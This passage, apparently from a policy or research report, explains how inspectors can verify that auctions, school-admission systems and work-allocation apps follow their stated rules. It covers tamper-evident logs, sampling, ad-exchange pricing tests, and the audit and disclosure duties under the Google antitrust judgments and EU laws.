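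The operator must also show that it has only added to the log. *PDFS* (2018), which describes a data service built on such a log, requires proof that every entry is still present and that each version is consistent with the earlier ones. Suppose the operator published a root after the first four bids. After eight bids, it can reveal the digest of bids 5–8, and anyone can combine this with the old root to compute the new root.

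A log's operator could show different roots to different people. *VAMS* (2018), which describes a system for auditing access to confidential data, has the operator sign every root. Two inconsistent signed roots are then evidence against the operator, but participants have to compare roots to find the inconsistency.

A bidder cannot get a complete receipt until the tree is finished. *Accountability of Things* (2023) describes a logging system for smart devices that shortens the wait by issuing a partial receipt as soon as one branch is complete and publishing the missing digests later. Until the receipt arrives, the bidder can rely on an acknowledgement from the operator, as in the auction system by Minaei and colleagues.

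Receipts expose dropped bids only if someone checks them. If each bidder has a 5 per cent chance of checking, an operator who drops one bid has a 5 per cent chance of being caught, and one who drops 50 has about a 92 per cent chance. Receipts do not expose fake bids, because the operator can issue itself a valid receipt for each one.

Kroll and colleagues use the term "procedural regularity" for the consistent application of an announced rule. To make it verifiable, they propose that the authority publish cryptographic commitments to the rule, the inputs and the outcome of each decision. If someone disputes a decision, a court or other overseer can have the commitments opened and repeat the calculation. The authority must also record the seed for any random choices.

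The technology for tamper-evident logs is now routine. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) notes that Certificate Transparency, a system for logging the certificates that identify websites, already uses Merkle trees across the internet. The paper's own system processes more than 130,000 records a second and needs under 5 megabytes of memory for 100,000 records. Cost is therefore hardly a reason for a school system or auction house not to keep such a log.

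### How many runs to check

If the operator has altered a share p of its runs and the inspector replays n of them at random, her chance of finding at least one altered run is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of runs altered | 100 replays | 300 replays | 3,000 replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 26% |

If all 300 replays come out right, an inspector can be 95 per cent confident that the operator altered no more than about 1 per cent of its runs, but she has learned almost nothing about whether it rigged one particular sale.

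When ordinary software applies the rule, an inspector may be able to replay every run with little computing power. Sampling is more useful for slower work, such as rerunning a large AI model, measuring the distance from a child's home to a school, or contacting bidders to confirm that they exist. If 2 per cent of the bidders in a log are fake, a random sample of 150 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one fake.

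Sampling all sales with equal probability is a poor defence against someone who rigs only the largest. Suppose a public body makes 9,990 sales at $100 and ten at $100,000, and an official rigs all ten large ones. The rigged sales make up 0.1 per cent of all sales but about half of the money. An inspector who replays 300 randomly chosen sales has only a 26 per cent chance of catching him.

Suppose ten equally large sales make up half the total value, and the operator rigged all ten. If an inspector picks sales with probability proportional to their value, each pick has an even chance of being a large sale, and five picks give her a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the operator rigged only one of the ten, she would need about 59 picks for a 95 per cent chance of finding it, so she should replay all ten instead. She still needs a random sample of the small sales, because the operator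 could take a little from each if she never checked them.

The operator must not be able to predict the sample. The inspector can draw it by public lottery after the root is public, as in the earlier school example. The lottery also stops her from picking only runs she expects to be clean.

### Test participants

An inspector without access to the records can submit her own reports and see how the operator treats them. Kroll and colleagues cite a study of new-car sales in which dealers offered women and minority testers worse prices than white men, even though all the testers bargained the same way. Reading the dealers' written policies would probably not have revealed this.

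A tester who bids $10 and $5 under two names in a sealed-bid auction and pays $9 can prove no more than any other bidder, unless she knows who else took part. Test participants can also do harm. A fictitious child in a real school match might take a real child's seat, unless the inspector chooses a ranking and priority that cannot win a place.

An inspector has more control if she can run a copy of the system and set everyone's bids. *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms* (Milionis and Pires, 2026) calculates how many trials she needs to test whether an unknown rule rewards lying. The method uses the fact that in a strategy-proof auction, a bidder who raises her bid can never get less. The inspector picks one bidder, sets random bids for the others, and varies only that bidder's bid. If the bidder wins at $5 but loses at $8, the rule is not strategy-proof.

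With n bidders, the test takes roughly n/ε trials, where ε is the share of bid combinations at which the result would have to change to make the rule strategy-proof. With 20 bidders and an ε of 1 per cent, it takes on the order of 2,000 trials, or more with logarithmic factors included. Milionis and Pires prove that no test can work with far fewer trials.

They also prove that finding a single hidden violation can require an impractical number of tests. Thirty bidders who can each bid only high or low can produce more than a billion combinations, and the inspector might have to try a large share of them. This kind of test would be unlikely to catch a programmer who made the system favour one bidder at one exact set of bids.

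The test also has to check payments, because a first-price auction always picks the highest bidder and would pass a test that checked only the winners. Milionis and Pires show that checking both takes about the same number of trials, though the version that achieves this can require far more computing.

### Tests of advertising auctions

Advertisers take part in so many auctions that their bills can serve as evidence. Researchers have used such billing data to test whether exchanges that announced second-price auctions really ran them.

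Yuan, Wang and Zhao (2013), in *Real-time Bidding for Online Advertising*, studied a British exchange that was supposed to charge the second-highest bid. They sampled about 53 million ad displays from February to May 2013 and counted those where the advertiser paid exactly what it bid. These made up about 40 per cent of displays and 55.4 per cent of the cost, so on average they cost nearly twice as much as the others.

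Yuan and colleagues attribute this to soft floors. A bid below a soft floor can still win, unlike one below an ordinary reserve price, but the bidder then pays the full bid. A publisher that sets a very high soft floor therefore turns a second-price auction into a first-price one. The exchange offered this setting openly to publishers, but advertisers did not always know about it. An exchange could thus have followed its internal procedure while breaking the rule it had described to bidders.

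Five years later, Wilson (2018), in *Questioning Second-Price Auctions in Ad Tech*, examined the bills of AdRoll, a company that buys advertising for others. Wilson looked only at auctions that four exchanges had labelled second-price:

| Exchange | Prices AdRoll paid |
|---|---|
| A | Often a small fraction of the bid |
| B | Usually the full bid |
| C | Often the full bid, or about 90 per cent of it |
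| D | Almost never a small fraction of the bid |

The pattern at exchange C is especially suspicious, since a rival's bid has no reason to keep landing at 90 per cent of AdRoll's.

Wilson also compared AdRoll's actual gains with what it should have gained, given a model of rival bids. Suppose an ad is worth 0.8 to the bidder and the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A truthful bidder wins 80 per cent of the time at an average price of 0.4, and gains 0.32 per auction. If the exchange charged 90 per cent of the winning bid, the gain would be only 0.064. AdRoll's gains were fairly close to the prediction at exchange A and far below it at the other three.

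This is good evidence that something was wrong, but it does not prove cheating. Wilson acknowledges that rivals may bid differently on different exchanges, that some websites collect bids in an earlier round elsewhere, and that AdRoll and an exchange may have misunderstood each other about the auction type. Without waiting for an answer, AdRoll trained a program to predict when it would be charged close to its full bid, and lowered its bids accordingly. In trials, this earned more for its customers than trusting the exchanges' labels.

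An advertiser can get stronger evidence by deliberately changing its bids. *Dynamic Mechanism Design in Complex Environments* (Deng, 2020) describes a test in which the advertiser randomly raises some bids by a fixed percentage, lowers others by the same percentage and leaves the rest alone. The advertiser then compares the average difference between bid and price across the three groups, counting lost auctions as zero. The table shows this difference for a bidder who values an ad at $10 and whose strongest rival bids $5. In the last column, the exchange charges 20 per cent of the winning bid plus 80 per cent of the second-highest.

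| Bid | Second-price | First-price | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 | $4 | $0 | $3.20 |
| $10 | $5 | $0 | $4.00 |
| $11 | $6 | $0 | $4.80 |

Raising the bid from $10 to $11 adds $1 to the difference in a true second-price auction, 80 cents in the mixture, and nothing in a first-price auction.

Deng tried the test on more than 20 million records of one large advertiser's auctions on the Google Ad Exchange over seven days. The bids were real, but Deng simulated the exchange's conduct. When the advertiser varied its bids by 5 or 9 per cent, the test detected even the 20 per cent mixture, the smallest tried. With variations of 1 per cent, which cost the advertiser very little, the test detected mixtures of 40 per cent or more. It raised no false alarm when the simulated exchange ran honest second-price auctions.

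A second test checks whether an exchange uses today's bids to set tomorrow's reserve prices. The advertiser bids too high on some websites and too low on others for one day, then returns to normal. If its later gains are smaller where it had bid high, its own bids have probably raised its reserves. When bids were varied by up to 20 per cent, the test worked for every mixture of auction types except a pure first-price auction, where an advertiser that bids its true value gains nothing, whatever the reserve. The day of altered bids cost the advertiser a little over 3 per cent of its gains. *Testing Dynamic Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* (2019) presents both tests.

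*Testing Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* (2018) shows that adding a fixed amount to every bid can mislead an advertiser testing how its bids affect reserve prices. Suppose the advertiser bids $1 on 60 per cent of ads and $3 on the rest. An exchange maximizing revenue from this advertiser would set a reserve of $3, which earns an average of $1.20 per ad, compared with $1 from a reserve of $1. If the advertiser adds $1 to every bid, the best reserve falls to $2, which earns $2 per ad, compared with $1.60 from a reserve of $4. The advertiser would wrongly conclude that higher bids lead to lower reserves. Raising every bid by the same percentage avoids this problem.

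*Statistical Tests of Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions*, by Munoz Medina, Lahaie and colleagues, finds that the test is inconclusive unless the advertiser groups its auctions the same way the exchange does when it sets reserve prices. If the exchange sets one reserve per website, the advertiser has to vary its bids website by website. The paper adds that business constraints on the reserve can hide the effect of past bids.

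*A Data-Driven Metric of Incentive Compatibility* (2020) turns the same idea into a score, which is 1 for a truthful auction and 0 for a first-price auction. In Deng's simulations, setting reserve prices from a bidder's past bids lowered the score of a second-price auction from 1 to 0.8. Charging the winner's full bid one time in five would lower it by the same amount.

All these tests measure whether bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them, so a failure is evidence of rule-breaking only if the operator promised an auction with that property. An exchange that openly runs first-price auctions would fail without breaking any promise. Now that major exchanges have switched to that format, other deductions deserve more attention. AdExchanger's *Dynamic take rates are a market wide squeeze disguised as innovation*, an opinion column, complains of commissions that vary from bid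 to bid. If an exchange deducts 20 per cent from a $10 bid and 5 per cent from a $9 bid, the publisher would receive $8 from the higher bid and $8.55 from the lower one. The column urges buyers to ask every exchange how its commission varies and to record the answer, which would at least give an inspector a statement to test.

### Pooled records and source code

Participants can give an inspector more evidence by pooling their records. The auditability index measures how many participants must do this to establish a deviation with certainty, but an inspector can often build a strong statistical case with fewer.

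Suppose advertisers who place 30 per cent of all bids pool their records from a second-price exchange that has no reserve price. If members bid much like everyone else, another member's bid should have set the price in about 300 of every 1,000 auctions that a member wins. If the inspector finds a member's bid that matches the price in only 150, the exchange has probably been inventing prices in about half of the auctions, although any single unmatched price could have come from an outsider's bid. The inspector can also compare what buyers paid with what sellers received, which neither side can do alone.

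Inspectors with access to the program can run more powerful tests. Kroll and colleagues rank testing from the outside as the weakest way to understand software, because a tester who sees an odd result often can't tell what caused it. An inspector with the code can look for unusual conditions that random trials miss, such as a line that contains one bidder's account number.

For some programs, an inspector can have a computer check a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input, for example, that no bidder pays more than they bid. The inspector also needs the change history to see who altered the program, when, and whether the operator announced the change.

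### Which claims to check

A perfect log can still contain false claims, for example when a family lies about its address to gain priority at a school. Checking every claim is expensive. *Selective Verification of Priority Claims in School Choice* (Bansal, Ertemel and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under deferred acceptance, a claim needs checking only if it could move the applicant across the school's admission cutoff, given some possible outcome of the other unchecked claims.

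Suppose a school has two seats and three applicants, and a lottery has ranked them Ella, Finn, Gita. Ella claims priority for living nearby, Gita claims a higher priority for having a sibling at the school, and Finn claims none. Ella gets a seat even if her claim is false, because only Gita could then rank ahead of her. Gita gets a seat only if her claim is true. The school therefore needs to check only Gita's claim.

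Under their procedure, each school checks one claim that could matter, takes account of the result and repeats until no remaining claim could change its choice. It does this in every round of deferred acceptance. Bansal and colleagues prove that the final placements are the same as if the system had checked every claim at the start. They simulated 300 markets, each with 1,000 students and 50 schools:

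| Claims checked | Average number of checks | Always gives the right placements? |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim submitted | 4,214 | Yes |
| Each claim when the student applies to that school | 1,577 | Yes |
| Only claims that could change the school's choice | 1,000 | Yes |
| Only claims at the school where a student is placed | 802 | No |

The cheapest option fails because a false claim can change the result even if the liar ends up with nothing. Suppose North and South have one seat each:

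1. Ella and Finn apply to North, and Gita applies to South. Finn falsely claims to live near North, so North takes him and rejects Ella.
2. Ella applies to South, where her lottery rank is better than Gita's, and displaces her.
3. Gita applies to North, where she really does have a sibling, and displaces Finn.

Ella is now at South, Gita is at North, and Finn has no place. An inspector who checks only the placed students finds that Gita's sibling is real and approves the result. Without Finn's lie, Ella would have been at North and Gita at South, their first choices.

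In simulations, Bansal and colleagues chose 12,500 claims that had mattered at some point but did not belong to a student's final placement, and made them false one at a time. Only 37 changed the result, but those moved an average of 4.2 students each. Because the researchers picked claims for their potential to do harm, these figures do not measure how often real audits would fail.

The procedure is meant for the school system itself, but an inspector could follow it while replaying a run. About 1,000 checks would then cover every claim that mattered in a market of this size, whereas a random sample of 1,000 could miss some. However, the procedure assumes that every check gives the right answer, and it examines only claims on record. If an official deleted Gita's sibling claim, the inspector would have nothing to check. Gita could detect the deletion herself if her receipt listed her claims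 as well as her ranking of schools.

### How an operator can get around an audit

Volkswagen programmed its engine software to defeat official emissions tests. An allocation system could likewise follow its rules for accounts known to belong to inspectors and break them for everyone else. The best protection is to audit ordinary runs after they have finished, using records that the operator had to lock at the time. Bidders' experiments are also hard to recognise, because a bid 5 per cent above normal looks like any other bid. But an exchange could still apply its rules correctly to its largest advertisers, who are best able to run such tests, so smaller advertisers need to pool their data.

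Missing records are harder to deal with. An operator might never log a bid, or might log a correct result and then ignore it. The officials who bypassed Washington's school lottery would have left no trace in the lottery's log. An inspector can find such cases by comparing the log with records kept by other people or for other purposes, such as school attendance lists or bank payments. Test participants can check that the operator acknowledges every report it receives.

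If the operator has destroyed records or refuses to open a commitment, Kroll and colleagues suggest that the overseer may assume the worst about their contents. Otherwise, an operator with something to hide would be better off destroying the records than disclosing them. US courts can already make a similar assumption when a party deliberately destroys electronic evidence.

An auditor whom the operator chooses and pays has an incentive to find few violations. Participants or a public body can appoint the auditor instead, but the operator may still control what she sees. Deng's research, for instance, used Google's own auction logs and drew on work done during internships there. Few outsiders could repeat that work on the same data, though this is no reason to doubt the results. With a published root, a second inspector who has access to the log can check that her records match the first inspector's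 and repeat the replays. An auditor who knows that a rival may do this has more to lose by overlooking a violation. Advertisers can test their own bills without the operator's permission.

Finally, the rule may change after the inspector leaves. Kroll and colleagues point out that some machine-learning systems update themselves after every query, so any published description of them is immediately out of date. The operator can record a digest of the current program and model with every run and keep the old versions for replay. If a run's digest matches no announced version, the inspector knows, without replaying the run, that the program or model has changed.

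Storing every version of a constantly changing system may be impractical. *Auditable data structures* (2023) describes an alternative in which the auditor starts from an older version she already trusts, repeats every recorded change and compares the result with the current version. This method suits a public-housing waiting list, where each day's order depends on all earlier additions and removals.

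## Legal duties to disclose rules and permit inspection

Advertisers can test their own bills, but most other audit methods need records that an operator would rather keep private. In the United States, Google must open some of its records after losing two antitrust cases. In the European Union, four laws impose duties on wider groups of operators. All of these duties let some authority investigate, but none requires an operator to prove to a participant that their result followed from the stated rule.

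### Changes to Google's search auction

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) requires Google to report periodically on changes to the auction for text ads beside search results. The reports go to the governments that brought the case and to a technical committee of five experts. For each change, Google must include its public disclosure or explain why none was needed. The governments can challenge a disclosure they consider inadequate.

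The duty has two large gaps. It covers only certain types of change, which the governments propose and the court approves. Google also doesn't have to report experiments on part of its traffic, only the changes that result from them. Suppose Google tries a higher reserve price on 5 per cent of searches for three months and then drops the idea. Advertisers in those auctions would have paid more under an unannounced rule, and Google would not have to report it.

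The committee's powers are much broader than the reporting duty. At Google's expense, it can interview staff, inspect documents and systems, and study the source code and algorithms under a confidentiality agreement. The governments can also demand records, data and sworn answers. An inspector could use these powers to replay individual auctions if Google has kept the inputs. But the committee's job is to check compliance with the judgment, which does not order Google to run every auction by its announced rule. An overcharge would concern the committee mainly if it were evidence of a change that Google should have reported.

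An advertiser can complain to the committee, which may keep her name secret, but the judgment gives her no other rights. The committee's reports are confidential, and its members may not speak publicly about their work. Judge Amit Mehta also declined to order Google to give advertisers more detailed data on the searches that triggered their ads. An advertiser who correctly suspects an overcharge might therefore never see the evidence.

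If Google disobeys, the court can hold it in contempt. The judgment took effect in February 2026 and lasts six years. For four years after it expires, the governments can still bring evidence of an earlier violation and ask for an extension of at least four years.

Little of this was working by mid-2026. The court appointed the first three members, Tammy Savage, Gerry Campbell and John Abowd, in January, according to MLex's *US judge signs off on committee overseeing Google search monopolization remedies* (2026). They began work in earnest on 30 March. The Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) shows that in early May the governments had not yet proposed which auction changes Google must report, and the agreement on access to source code was still a draft. In August, the parties were still discussing legal protection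 for the committee's staff, according to the Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026).

Google and the enforcers have also argued about what Google may see. In a May order published by the US Department of Justice, Mehta warned that outsiders might hold back information if Google automatically got everything they told the committee. In October Google told the court that the enforcers' proposed measures went beyond the court's order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Both sides have appealed, and Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that they asked for a hearing as early as 9 December.

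### The request to open the ad server's code

In the display-advertising case, the US Department of Justice asked the court to make Google separate the "final auction logic", the code that picks the winning ad, from its ad server and release it under an open-source licence. Arielle Garcia of the advertising watchdog Check My Ads, who followed the trial, described this as a way to confirm that Google was not manipulating its auctions, according to AdExchanger's *How Google stands in the DOJ's ad tech antitrust suit*. In a court brief, Google called the plan damaging and unworkable. It offered to share data that would show publishers how the logic worked, and to give a monitor access to its data, technology and employees.

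On 2 September 2026, Judge Leonie Brinkema rejected the open-source proposal and the proposals to make Google sell parts of the business (PPC Land, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*, 2026).

Open code would have shown publishers a rule, but they would still have had to establish that the same code ran on the real bids. Suppose Google's exchange bids $3 for a space and a rival exchange bids $4. Under the published code, the rival would win. If the server had recorded the rival's bid as $2, Google's exchange would win under the same code, and reading the code would not reveal the error. A publisher could catch it by comparing the server's record of the bid with the rival's own record. Data on individual auctions are more useful than the code for that check, though ideally publishers would have both.

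The court ordered many changes to Google's conduct. The Department of Justice (2026) says that during the remedies phase Google also agreed to disclose how its "black-box" auctions work and to provide new data to customers and competitors. A court-appointed monitor and a technical committee will supervise compliance.

Their exact powers were still undecided in early October. Rijo (2026), in *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange*, describes a 41-page draft judgment that shows the two sides' preferred wordings side by side in square brackets. The sides disagreed about issues including rights to data and the monitor's authority, and the judge had not yet signed a final judgment. The draft covers display ads on ordinary web pages, but not search, social media, mobile apps or streaming. Google is appealing in this case too.

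The remedies will last six years instead of the 15 the government wanted. Montoya (2026) criticises this in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* and notes that the judge also rejected almost all the proposed protections against retaliation. That could weaken verification, since a publisher that notices a suspicious result may hesitate to report a company it relies on to sell its ad space.

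The US Department of Justice had argued that rules of conduct alone would require Google to act against its economic incentives and the court to supervise it indefinitely. The argument resembles the case for credible auctions. Selling the exchange would have removed one of Google's motives for favouring it, whereas a monitor has to catch any favouritism that occurs.

### Prices and fees under the Digital Markets Act

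The EU's Digital Markets Act applies to platforms the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers. Google, Amazon and Meta are gatekeepers for their advertising services. Since March 2024, Article 5 has required them to give advertisers who ask for it free daily information on each of their ads. This includes the price and fees the advertiser paid, what the publisher received, and the metrics used to calculate these amounts. If the publisher doesn't consent to sharing what it received, the advertiser gets only a daily average of what publishers received. Publishers have matching rights. Article 6 also gives advertisers and publishers access to the gatekeeper's measuring tools and the data they need to verify the advertising space for themselves.

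Suppose a gatekeeper runs a second-price auction, keeps 20 per cent of the price, and receives bids of $10 and $5. The advertiser should pay $5 and the publisher should get $4. If the gatekeeper charges the advertiser $9 but passes on $4, the two sides will notice the missing money. If it charges $9 and passes on $7.20, the figures match the 20 per cent fee even though the price is wrong. The Act helps to expose hidden fees, but it does not entitle the advertiser to see the losing bid that should have set her price.

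The Commission can demand data and algorithms, inspect premises, require explanations and appoint outside experts. It can fine a gatekeeper up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or up to 20 per cent for a repeated offence.

### Audits and researchers under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year and to give the auditor access to data and premises. The audit reports are public, apart from confidential passages.

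The auditors check whether platforms comply with the duties in the Digital Services Act. Article 27 requires platforms to state the main parameters of the systems that recommend content to users, so an auditor can test whether a system ranks content as the platform has described. This is closer to verifying a stated rule than anything in the Digital Markets Act, though an auditor tests samples and cannot confirm every result. The Digital Services Act's advertising duties cover who paid for an ad and whom it targeted. They don't require a platform to describe how its auction sets prices, so an auditor has no statement about prices to test.

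Since 29 October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have also been able to request a platform's internal data. Their research has to concern systemic risks, such as threats to elections or fundamental rights. A study of whether an ad system discriminates against women might qualify, but an advertiser could not use this process to check her bill. A platform can object that the data would reveal trade secrets, but it then has to propose another way of providing access.

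Fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for defects in its public ad archive and for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

### Logs under the AI Act

The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. The developer and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. High-risk uses include assigning people to schools and allocating work according to behaviour or personal traits. The Act does not list advertising auctions or public tenders as high-risk.

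National authorities can ask for the logs and documentation. They can get the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. Fines for breaking these duties go up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as school admissions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

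Even then, the logs may not be enough to replay the allocation. Article 12 requires records that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but it lists specific contents only for certain biometric systems. It doesn't expressly require a school system to log every ranking and priority, or to make the log tamper-evident. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short. Boston announced its 2019 grading fault only in August 2020, and an operator that kept logs for the minimum period could have deleted them by then.

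The Act may not cover the simplest allocation systems, because its definition of AI is not meant to include software that only executes rules written by people. A program that runs deferred acceptance would probably fall outside that definition, and so would Gothenburg's faulty distance calculation. These systems would be the easiest to check by replay.

### Work assigned by an app

The Platform Work Directive covers people who get work through digital platforms, such as couriers and taxi drivers, whether or not they are employees. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, a courier generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company.

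Platforms must tell workers which automated systems make or support decisions about them, including those about assignments and pay. They must describe the main parameters and their relative importance, and must give notice before making changes that affect working conditions. Workers' representatives and national authorities can get more detailed information. Larger platforms may have to pay for an expert to help the representatives understand it.

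A worker can ask for an explanation of any decision that such a system made or supported, and can then request a human review. The platform must answer that request within two weeks. If the decision violated her rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, compensate her.

Suppose a platform has told its drivers that each job goes to the nearest free driver. A driver who was 400 metres from a job asks why somebody else got it, and the platform replies that the other driver was 300 metres away. This may satisfy the duty to explain, but she can't check the distance without the other driver's location. If she goes to court, the judge can order the platform to produce the relevant evidence, including confidential information. Data-protection authorities can also investigate and impose fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

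### What each duty establishes

A duty to describe a rule lets inspectors compare results with it. A duty to announce changes lets them determine which version applied on a given day, and a duty to keep records lets them examine past runs. An operator could still charge a bidder the wrong price while complying with all three duties.

| Legal source | What compliance mainly establishes | Who could check an individual result |
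|---|---|---|
| Google search judgment | Google announced or reported certain changes | The technical committee and the governments |
| Google display-ad remedies | Google described its auctions | Possibly the monitor, depending on the final wording |
| Digital Markets Act | Records exist of prices, fees and payments | The Commission |
| Digital Services Act | The platform described its ranking, and an auditor tested the description | The auditor and the Commission |
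| AI Act | Records exist | National authorities |
| Platform Work Directive | The platform described its system, announced changes and gave reasons | Data-protection authorities and courts |

An authority has to decide to use the powers in the right-hand column, and it is unlikely to do so over one advertiser's $4. The Digital Services Act comes closest to a routine check because its audits happen every year even if no one complains, but they do not cover auction prices. The directive is the most useful to an individual because she can demand an answer about her own case, though the answer comes from the company she suspects.

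A law could make individual results checkable by combining duties that already exist separately. The operator would have to lock its rule and records at the time of each run, keep them for several years, and let an outsider rerun a random sample. None of the four EU laws expressly requires all of this.

### Trade secrets, gaming and cost

Operators object that if they must disclose a rule, competitors could copy it. Both courts took this objection seriously. Mehta's judgment protects Google's trade secrets when it announces auction changes, and Brinkema refused to open the code. But inspectors can examine a rule without revealing it to competitors, as the search committee can by reading the code in confidence.

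The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar compromise in a 2025 case about a woman in Austria who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data. If the company claimed that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show the information to an authority or court, which would decide how much she could see.

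Zero-knowledge proofs could reduce the conflict further. Google could commit to its auction program, let the technical committee examine it once, and then prove to an advertiser that this program had set her price. She would see neither the program nor the other bids, so trade secrecy is a weak objection here. The committee would still have to check that the other bids were real. Google would probably supply proofs only after the fact, for auctions that an advertiser or inspector selected.

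The second objection is that participants will game a rule once they know it. This is a good reason to hide the signals a platform uses to detect fraudulent ads, but not to hide how it calculates the price. Bidders in a second-price auction, for example, can safely bid their true values only if they know the rule. An operator could publish the payment formula and show the signals only to inspectors.

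Cost matters more for small operators than for Google. Tamper-evident logs are cheap, but expert inspectors are expensive, and a school district can't afford a permanent technical committee. The EU partly allows for this by requiring annual audits only of the largest platforms. A small operator could keep a complete log and pay for a replay only after a complaint or for a random sample.

Inspection also takes time to organise. In the search case, Mehta expected that setting up the committee and its procedures would take one year of the six-year judgment. Google's auctions continue during that year, so any records Google doesn't keep will be unavailable to inspectors later.
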